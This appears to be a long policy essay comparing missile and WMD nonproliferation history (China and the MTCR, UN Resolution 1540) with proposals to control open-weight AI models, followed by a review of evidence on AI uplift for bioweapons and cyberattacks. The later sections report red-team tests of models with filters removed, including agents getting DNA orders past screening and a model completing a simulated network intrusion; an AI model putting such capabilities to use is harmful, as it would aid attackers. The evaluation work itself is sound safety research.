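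Other Chinese companies were developing new missiles purely for export. The government had cut its military orders and told its defence factories to earn their own revenue, and the makers of the M-9, which had a range of 600 km, and the M-11 hoped to sell them to Syria, Pakistan, Iran and Libya. Officials who wanted to restrain these companies had little power over them. Relatives of the country's leaders ran several of the companies, and Deng Xiaoping's son-in-law was for many years the general manager of the one that sold the DF-3s.

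From 1992 China made a series of promises to the United States. Each one closed a gap in the one before.

| Year | What China promised | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | To follow the original MTCR guidelines and thresholds | Whether the M-11 exceeded them |
| 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever their advertised range | Parts and production technology |
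| 1998 | Not to help India or Pakistan build ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons | Which missiles these were |
| 2000 | Not to help any country develop such missiles, now defined as able to carry 500 kg for 300 km; to publish export rules | Contracts already signed, and the date of the rules |
| 2002 | To license exports under published regulations and a control list | How well officials would enforce them |

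China made its first promise on missile exports after the United States imposed sanctions in June 1991 over M-11 technology sold to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked exports to China of fast computers and of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. That November, Secretary of State James Baker made the first public visit to Beijing by a senior American official since the Tiananmen killings of 1989. He was about to leave without a deal when the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, agreed to one. The two governments then described it differently in public, and President Bush had to ask the Chinese premier in person for a letter confirming the deal. The letter arrived in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions.

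In September 1992 Bush, who was behind in his campaign for re-election, announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China saw this as a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales. A former CIA official later told Congress that 34 M-11 missiles reached Pakistan that November. Medeiros thinks China probably sent them in retaliation. From then on, Chinese negotiators treated American arms sales to Taiwan as proliferation too, and wanted both sides to show restraint.

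The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993, and China threatened to reconsider its 1992 promise. That summer American warships had also followed a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, because the CIA believed it was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States did not apologise, and Chinese officials who had been willing to believe American intelligence grew more sceptical of it.

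China stopped exporting complete missiles above the MTCR threshold after the October 1994 agreement, but its companies kept selling parts and production equipment. They helped Pakistan build a factory for its own version of the M-11. When American diplomats protested in 1995, Chinese diplomats said for the first time that China had never accepted the MTCR's annex, which lists the controlled items.

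China made further promises at two summits. In 1997 it agreed to stop selling Iran anti-ship cruise missiles, which had too short a range for the MTCR to cover. In 1998 it agreed to "actively study" membership and made the promise about India and Pakistan. At the same summit, Clinton said publicly in China that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. Chinese companies nevertheless increased their help to Pakistan late that year. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, and China broke off talks on proliferation for about a year.

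The promise of November 2000 ended another dispute over sanctions, but within a year Washington imposed new ones on a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan. In August 2002, two months before President Jiang Zemin visited President George W. Bush in Texas, China published its missile export regulations and a control list that resembled the MTCR's. China applied for membership in 2004, but the members could not agree to admit it, though they admitted Bulgaria that year. The United States doubted that China enforced its new rules. Washington had imposed sanctions on entities in China for missile-related transfers in 2003, after the regulations came into force, according to a State Department compliance report (2005).

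### What changed Chinese behaviour

*Reluctant Restraint*, a later book by Medeiros on the same history, argues that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in China's gradual recognition of the dangers of proliferation. The earlier study is more cautious about missiles, finding that American policy changed China's nuclear exports much more than its missile exports. It also finds that Washington could achieve only as much as China's acceptance of the rules, ability to carry them out and other foreign interests allowed.

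The United States sanctioned China over missiles for Pakistan in both 1991 and 1993, but the first round produced an agreement in about five months and the second took fourteen. In 1991 Deng wanted to end China's isolation after Tiananmen, and he needed to show conservatives in Beijing that dealing with the West brought results. In 1993 Clinton was also threatening to withdraw normal trade terms unless China improved its human rights record, which Chinese leaders saw as an attack on their rule. The missile talks made progress only after he dropped that threat in June 1994. Washington could offer to lift the sanctions in return for an agreement, but the sanctions could not make Beijing want one.

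China's incentives were mainly commercial at first. In 1988 the Reagan administration offered to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, and at about the same time Deng gave a vague assurance about missile sales. Each launch earned $15 million to $30 million and carried less political risk than a missile sale. Demand for Chinese weapons also fell after the Iran–Iraq war, so companies had less reason to export complete missiles. In 1998, however, China rejected an American package that included more satellite launches and support for Chinese membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime. Medeiros argues that Chinese opposition was by then mainly political, while Washington was still offering a commercial reward.

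Concern for its reputation partly explains when China made its promises. Several came when Chinese leaders wanted a successful summit or, in 2000, a good start with whoever won the American presidential election. Some Foreign Ministry officials also thought that a responsible major power would eventually have to join the missile control regime. But China cared mostly about its standing in Washington, and it complied less when relations with the United States worsened.

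The evidence that Chinese officials came to share American fears is weakest for missiles. China did change its mind about other weapons. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, point out that in the 1990s China signed three major arms control treaties it had attacked for years. But as Chinese specialists studied the MTCR more closely, many became more critical of it. They regarded a missile without a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead as an ordinary weapon, less useful than a good strike aircraft.

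Chinese leaders also had less to fear from missile sales. An M-11 in Pakistan threatened India, China's rival, and a cruise missile in Iran threatened American ships and Gulf oil. As in the supplier example, China got the full value of the sale while others bore most of the harm. Its promises on missiles were therefore largely favours to the United States, and it could withhold them after an American arms sale to Taiwan. A Chinese promise on open-weight models would be just as fragile if Beijing made it mainly to please Washington, but more durable if Chinese leaders believed that terrorists could use such a model to harm China.

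### Cancelled rockets and missing suppliers

The MTCR's best-known success is the cancellation of Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina called it a satellite launcher, but American intelligence reported in 1988 that the aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. West European companies had been helping, including some from countries that had just joined the MTCR. The members singled out the project at a meeting in Rome that September, and Argentina announced the cancellation in 1990.

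Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the members' embargo and American pressure. Arms Control Today gives more weight to political change in Argentina and the country's safer neighbourhood. It also notes that Egypt was receiving around $2 billion a year in American aid, and that Iraq left to build its own missiles. These explanations are compatible, since the embargo made the rocket slower and more expensive to build, and Argentina had fewer reasons to keep paying for it.

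Brazil is a clearer example of delay. According to Bowen, the embargo nearly halted work on its satellite launcher. Brazil gave up its offensive missile programmes and joined the MTCR in 1995, which let it keep the launcher and buy parts for it from other members. The Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* describes this kind of access as a strong incentive to join, but also says the regime's success is inseparable from the wider political changes of the period.

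Embargoes worked less well against governments that were already isolated. North Korea exported Scuds and the technology to make them to Iran and Syria, and American sanctions did little because North Korea had almost no trade to lose. Iran later developed its own missiles. The Khorramshahr, which it displayed in 2017, is probably derived from a North Korean design that began with Soviet technology. Iran has also supplied ballistic missiles to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Since the end of 2023, Russia, an MTCR member, has fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine.

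Pikayev (2001) wrote that missile launches by North Korea and Iran in 1998 had dramatically shown the MTCR to be inadequate. Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, similarly concludes that the MTCR may weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot ultimately stop it from building missiles. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, is more favourable, saying that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction has been held down "to a remarkable degree". Few countries have such missiles, as Spector says, but the MTCR only delayed the determined states Mistry describes, and it delayed them least when they could buy from North Korea.

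### Following rules that others wrote

Chinese officials objected to the MTCR partly because they had no part in writing it. Work on the M-9 and M-11 had begun in 1984 and 1985, so by the time the regime was announced in 1987, Chinese companies had already invested in missiles it covered. The rules also restricted missiles, which China could sell, but not strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers. In 1991 China's president, Yang Shangkun, quoted a proverb to an American magazine: "Only magistrates are allowed to set fires." American officials had defended the distinction in 1987, saying that missiles were faster and harder to see coming, and that nobody could impose similar controls on an aircraft trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

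China's alternative was to discuss all arms exports at the United Nations. *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (Graham and Mistry, 2006) also favoured treaties, which would be open to more countries than a club of exporters. A universal treaty would have been fairer but much harder to agree on, and China might not have accepted limits on its own arsenal.

A government that follows the rules without being a member has no vote when the members change them. China accepted the 1987 guidelines but refused the 1993 revision. It also lacks the protection that members have under a 1990 American law, which requires sanctions on foreign companies that trade in forbidden missile technology but generally exempts sales that another member's government has approved. The United States could therefore punish a Chinese company for an export that Beijing considered lawful, whereas it had to raise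 a similar disagreement over a French export with the French government.

India joined the MTCR in 2016. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) suggests that India may have wanted the other members to accept its existing missiles as legitimate. Because members admit newcomers by consensus, India can now block China's admission, as China has blocked India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

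The United States has relaxed its own reading of the rule. Large military drones can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so they fall into Category I, although the rule was aimed mainly at missiles. China, which was not bound by the presumption of denial in the same way, sold armed drones to countries that Washington had turned down. The United States tried to get the controls changed within the MTCR, then announced in July 2020 that it would treat selected drones slower than 800 km/h as if they belonged to Category II. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020) defended this as a responsible way to apply the existing guidelines. Critics quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought it would give other exporters more ways around the guidelines.

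The American case was reasonable, since a slow drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon. But throughout the 1990s, Washington had told Beijing that China could not interpret the 300 km limit to suit its exports. If American companies drafted a release threshold for AI models and their government then asked China to accept it, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask who could reinterpret it later.

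## How did Resolution 1540 bind every state?

The supplier groups had no authority over countries outside them, and by early 2004 the exposure of the Khan network had shown that some important factories were in those countries. A new treaty would have bound only the governments that joined it. The UN Security Council took a quicker route on 28 April 2004, when all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

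The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to give binding orders when it finds a threat to international peace. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it had used this power in Resolution 1373 to order all states to stop the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1373 drew on a treaty that governments had already negotiated (Datan, 2005, *Security Council Resolution 1540*), but Resolution 1540 had no such treaty to draw on.

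### Bargaining among the five

President Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. He wanted all states to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. The United States then spent months negotiating with the other permanent members of the Security Council (Britain, China, France and Russia) before the ten elected members joined the talks in March 2004.

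A December 2003 draft of the resolution called on states to prevent, "and if necessary interdict", shipments that would contribute to proliferation. The wording matched that of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition that the United States had launched that May to intercept such cargoes at sea, in the air and on land. China was wary of the initiative, probably in part because American warships had followed a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, in 1993 on the basis of bad intelligence.

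China was the last of the five permanent members to accept the draft, and only after the word "interdict" was removed. The final text calls on states to take "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", consistent with international law. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the idea of interdiction survived in this vaguer phrase. China and the United States could each interpret it as they liked. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the Council that the reference to interdiction had been removed at China's request. On the day of the vote, the American representative, James Cunningham, said that the resolution called for action to "stop, impede, intercept" illicit cargoes, and invited all states to join the initiative. The United States and the Soviet Union had similarly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty vague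 about NATO's nuclear arrangements.

The United States also made a concession on follow-up. Under early drafts, governments would report to the Council's president or the UN Secretary-General, and the United States resisted setting up a committee until two weeks before the vote. Other changes strengthened the text. Between 16 and 19 December, the drafters added "equipment and technology" to the items states must control and invoked Chapter VII for two of the paragraphs. By January, Chapter VII covered all the operative paragraphs.

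### The objection to law-making

On 22 April 2004 the UN Security Council held an open debate, and more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. The record of the Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows that almost nobody disputed the resolution's aim, but many governments objected to the Council making the rule.

Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that a body in which five nuclear powers could veto any action was a poor choice to oversee nonproliferation. He also said the threat was not imminent enough to justify Chapter VII, since terrorists would find nuclear weapons very hard to acquire. India accepted that the matter was urgent but asked "who will monitor the monitors?" It refused in advance to accept duties from treaties it had not signed, and complained that export controls had often kept technology from responsible countries.

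In the afternoon session of the UN Security Council debate, Egypt said that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate, and Mexico worried about the precedent for other new issues on the world's agenda. Malaysia spoke at the same session for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which thought the Council could achieve its aim without Chapter VII and wanted a negotiated treaty to follow in due course.

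Pakistan and Cuba also feared that a powerful state would treat Chapter VII as permission to use force. The fear had some basis, because a year earlier the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq, citing their own reading of Council resolutions. The resolution's sponsors replied that any enforcement would need a separate Council decision.

Supporters of the resolution mainly defended the procedure by arguing that terrorists would not wait for a treaty. Britain's representative said nobody knew how long treaty talks would take or whether they would succeed. The General Assembly's convention against nuclear terrorism supports the British argument. Governments had been negotiating it for about six years when the Council voted on Resolution 1540. They finished it a year later, and it binds only the states that join.

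The drawback of moving quickly was that most of the governments that had to pass the new laws had played no part in writing the rule. Even the Philippines, which sponsored the resolution, told the Council that "those who are bound should be heard". But the critics did influence the text. The sponsors revised it three times and left each government to decide what laws it needed.

American officials wanted a vote before Pakistan took over the Council's presidency in May, which gave Pakistan some leverage. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where the Council adopted the resolution, Akram listed what Pakistan had obtained. The word "henceforth" in the preamble meant that the resolution did not cover past acts, so other governments could not use it to reopen Khan's earlier sales. A passage on carrying out nonproliferation treaties now applied only to those treaties' members,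 which spared Pakistan pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The committee would last no longer than two years. Akram added that Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites.

Germany and many non-aligned countries wanted the nuclear powers to reaffirm their promise to disarm. They got two references to disarmament, both in the preamble, which creates no duties. Datan suspects the sponsors left disarmament out of the early drafts so they would have something to concede.

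### What a government has to do

The first three operative paragraphs of the text that the UN Security Council adopted contain the main duties.

Paragraph 1 bars governments themselves from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. This closes the gap in Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans helping others make biological weapons but does not mention terrorists.

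Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce criminal laws that forbid any non-state actor to develop, make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.

Paragraph 3 is about the materials from which people make weapons. Suppose that a country has one institute that keeps dangerous bacteria for vaccine research. Its government then has four things to do:

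1. It must make sure that somebody accounts for the cultures and keeps them secure while the institute produces, uses, stores or transports them.
2. It must maintain physical protection, such as locks and guards.
3. It needs border controls and police work that can detect and stop smuggling and illegal brokering.
4. It must control exports, including goods that only pass through the country. The controls have to cover the final user and the financing and transport of a sale, and there must be penalties for breaking them.

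The provision on goods in transit would have applied to the Khan network's shipments through Dubai.

The resolution does not define an "appropriate" or "effective" measure. It also has no control list of its own, although Peru and South Africa asked for clearer lists. South Africa warned that without a list, hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics might not know whether the rules applied to them. Paragraph 6 only encourages governments to draw up national lists.

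A footnote in Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists, and that could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The word "arrangements" seems to bring in the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime without naming them. Pakistan had objected that nobody could impose the lists of closed groups on outsiders, and the text leaves unclear how far those lists bind a country that never accepted them.

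The drafters also avoided defining "terrorist", a term governments have disagreed about for decades. The resolution instead applies to anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This wording made agreement easier but left it unclear whether semi-official suppliers were covered. Datan doubts that the resolution could have been used against Khan's network, because the network was so closely tied to the Pakistani state.

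### The committee and its matrices

The 1540 Committee consists of all fifteen members of the Council and decides by consensus. Its experts study governments' reports and enter the results in a matrix, a standard table for each country. The matrix has separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and shows whether the country has a law on each point and a penalty for breaking it. The committee also matches governments that need help with others that offer it.

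The Council first gave the committee a two-year mandate and has repeatedly extended it. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it voted unanimously to extend the mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032 (UN, *9204th Meeting (AM)*, 2022). The committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027.

The chair of the 1540 Committee said in August 2025 that 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report. With later additions, the committee had received 539 reports. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, says 157 governments have named an official as their contact point.

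These totals are weak evidence of how well governments' controls work. The resolution called on governments to describe steps they had taken "or intend to take", and both the American and the British representatives said in 2004 that a first report need not show that the work was finished. Many reports are also old. Liberia sent its last one in 2013, and only two governments supplied additional information in the period covered by the chair's statement. The committee has no inspectors, and it describes its matrices as a way to organise assistance, not to measure compliance.

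Even a complete matrix would show only which laws a state has passed. Japan's 1982 law against biological weapons would count as an entry, but it did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from trying to make them. It is also hard to tell what the resolution changed, because some governments could report measures they had adopted decades earlier.

States have passed fewer laws than the reporting totals suggest. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, have passed export control laws. The other five still lacked such a law 22 years after the Council ordered them to control exports, in a region with some of the world's busiest ports. Albania's deputy defence minister told a conference in May 2026 that export controls were still not well enough understood, and Costa Rica was still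 drafting its national plan that spring.

Implementation probably also varies by type of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass criminal laws, and an international organisation presses them to do so. The nuclear treaty has the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body, so gaps in biological law are more likely to go unnoticed. The committee's chair told the Council in 2025 that full implementation of the resolution "remains a long-term task", according to the UN's *9973rd Meeting (AM)*.

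The committee also has trouble doing its own work. In March 2026 it had six experts instead of nine, and it had no chair because the Council was still arguing over who should lead its committees. The United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia insists that they act under the committee's strict direction. In November 2025 the American delegation complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Six drafts of the committee's 2025 programme failed. The 2026 programme passed with a single draft, and Laura Navalta, a British official who worked on it, told UNODA that it deliberately avoided areas likely to cause disagreement.

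### Why terrorists united the Council

South Africa complained in 2004 that the draft resolution ignored the spread of weapons to states. The sponsors would probably have lost the vote if the draft had covered that. Pakistan, India and Israel all had nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan sat on the Council, and India and Israel had powerful friends there. A rule on states would also have raised the question of the five permanent members' own arsenals.

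Terrorists had no such protectors. A government may want an ally to have missiles or a reactor, because the ally can balance a rival or pay for the goods, but it has much less reason to want a private group to have a nuclear or biological weapon outside the government's control. In the supplier example, the sale would be worth almost nothing to either side and could harm both. Russia's representative listed attacks in Moscow, Madrid and Tokyo as well as those of 11 September, and India said it had been a victim of terrorism for almost two decades.

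Governments also found the resolution easier to accept because it imposed a broad duty without inspections, a fixed list of controlled goods or an outside judge of their laws. Pakistan had argued only six days before the vote that the danger was not imminent, so its support owed at least as much to these concessions as to fear. A vote against the resolution would also have been awkward to explain so soon after Khan's confession.

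States still agree on the resolution's aim. In February 2022, when relations with the West were collapsing, Russia told the UN Security Council (2022) that it was "fully committed" to the resolution's purposes, although it had "serious concerns" about the text extending the committee's mandate. The disputes since then have been about what the committee and its experts may do.

### Does the resolution already cover AI?

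Some of Resolution 1540's wording is broad enough to cover language models, although its drafters were not thinking of them in 2004. Paragraph 2 requires every state to make it a crime to help a group make a nerve agent, whatever tool the helper uses, so it covers help given with a model. A government laboratory that knowingly gave such a group a capable model would violate paragraph 1.

Publishing weights for everyone is harder to bring under the resolution. A company that does so is not helping any particular group, and criminal laws on assistance usually require the helper to know or intend what the other person is doing. A government that merely allows the release is not obviously giving "support" to terrorists either. "Any form of support" could be read more strictly, especially if the government had been told that the model gave serious uplift. But other states could not rely on that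 reading to stop a release.

Paragraph 3 might offer a firmer basis, because "related materials" include technology. Technical data on a relevant control list, such as drawings of a centrifuge, is covered even when it is sent by email. Coverage of software is less certain because the footnote defining "related materials" does not mention it, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls some software under its dual-use rules. Israel proposed adding "services" to the definition, but the final text left the word out. This omission weakens the case for covering a chatbot that answers questions about pathogens, which is closer to a service than to equipment.

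The weights of a general-purpose model also fit badly into the supplier groups' lists, which describe particular goods and the know-how for making or using them. A model that can help with a weapon can also help with many tasks unrelated to weapons. Even if its weights contained listed know-how, publishing them would bring them under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's public-domain exemption.

However, the definition also refers to national control lists, which governments can change. If China or the United States listed models above a release threshold because they could help someone develop a biological weapon, those models would become "related materials" in that country. Paragraph 3 would then oblige its government to secure the weights and control their export. A willing government could therefore use the existing resolution, but a third country that wanted to publish similar models could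 leave them off its list.

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes broadening the resolution to explicitly address AI's effect on the spread of these weapons. The Council would have to adopt a new decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto, and this would revive the dispute over law-making that Mexico foresaw.

Specialists have begun to discuss less formal options. In September 2025, British universities started a project with the UN disarmament office on the resolution and emerging technologies (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, 2025). At a symposium in June 2026, its participants discussed AI and "intangible" transfers, in which technology crosses a border as data or advice. The committee could use its 2027 review to recommend that governments treat some model weights as controlled technology, but it works by consensus, so a single member could block the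 recommendation.

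## How much would open weights help terrorists make or use weapons?

Putting AI models on its control list would have drawbacks for a government, so it would want to know whether publishing weights makes attacks more likely. Past attacks provide little evidence. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* can only predict how such an event might happen. Researchers therefore rely on tests, and most of the biology tests have used closed models.

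### Measuring uplift

Knowledge tests are the cheapest method. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the American organisation SecureBio, covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI, a research group. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest closed flagship, scored about 61 percent with its biological filters switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Such a score measures a model's knowledge but doesn't show what a beginner could do with its answers.

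In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help is. SecureBio's virologists did this with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. They could follow up on vague answers, which a fixed test does not allow. But experts know what to ask and can spot mistakes, so they may get more from a model than a novice would.

Controlled trials measure uplift more directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Novices with AI were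 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The critique *Novice Uplift?* notes that average accuracy rose only from 5 to 17 percent, a ratio nearer 3.4, so novices with AI still got about five answers in six wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well. Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own trial of Claude Opus 4, which improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of 2.53, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

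A model can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success and still leave that chance small. Suppose that an attack requires four steps, and that a novice has a one-in-ten chance at each. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If a model triples the chance at two of the steps, the total rises to 9 in 10,000. That is a ninefold uplift, but any single attempt will still almost certainly fail. How much the uplift matters depends on how many people try, and on whether the model helps with the hardest steps or only with the easy ones. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews how far the usual biology tests are from estimating real-world risk.

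### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They practised on a harmless virus. They had goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions or teacher. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

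Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but chance could explain the difference (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had designed the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not transform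 what novices could do, but they may well have helped.

Researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

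Much of the failure therefore came from planning mistakes that better advice could have prevented. If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This probably overstates the possible gain, because people who choose well may also be more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is good evidence that trials of older models understate how much newer ones would help, although only another laboratory trial could show by how much.

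### Skills, materials and computing power

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to put into words. Both groups in the Cambridge trial rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

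Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and they had easier conditions than a terrorist would. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. Nobody had to evade the police, or turn the product into a weapon and spread it, which Aum did badly.

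Materials are a firmer barrier than skill where suppliers check their customers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, but AI may weaken this check too. In SecureBio's test of whether AI agents can get orders past commercial screening programs, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8 percent. The test was run on a computer without placing a real order, and OpenAI's public version refused every such request. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise needed to use it.

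Computing power is the weakest of the three barriers. Kimi, the AI service of the Beijing company Moonshot, describes its model K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which means roughly three trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten 150-gigabyte chips. Few people own such a machine, but anyone can rent one or pay a hosting company per question. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that a long research answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost five cents. A hosting company could watch for dangerous requests, so a careful group would rent the hardware and run its own copy. That costs more, but a group as rich as Aum could afford it.

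### Chemical and nuclear weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons, and SecureBio has not yet extended its own refusal tests to them. Someone could learn a reaction from a model but would still have to get the ingredients, some of which governments control, and carry out the work without being poisoned. Aum did this with trained chemists and no AI. A similar group today would have less to gain from a model than a small group without a chemist.

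Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use a chemical case to argue that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. A Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult chemistry, but it didn't involve a nerve agent or help from a language model. The case is therefore better evidence that the skill barrier is low than that AI lowers it. Chemical agents also don't spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would probably do less harm than an epidemic.

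Fissile material is a far greater obstacle to building a nuclear weapon than technical advice. No model can supply enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires an industrial plant. Even with Khan's designs, Iran took almost two decades to run centrifuges in significant numbers. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material, and guards at storage sites do more to prevent that than any rule about weights could. A capable model might shorten the work of a government's engineers, but that risk comes from third-party states rather than terrorists.

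### Cyberattack

A cyberattack differs from all of these because the model can carry it out itself, without a laboratory or ingredients. Testers can watch the model work on a realistic network. The evidence on open-weight models is also much better for cyberattacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government AI testing bodies, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The other was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

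| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws: overall score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws: attacker can run any program | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack: average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Network attack: complete runs | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

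The single complete run matters more than the average. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts against similar networks give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also an office network, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the model could attack the machinery of a power station.

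Other tests of open-weight models broadly agree with this one. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* now ranks GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, first among open-weight models on an index that combines several tests.

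Open-weight models are also cheap to use for this. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

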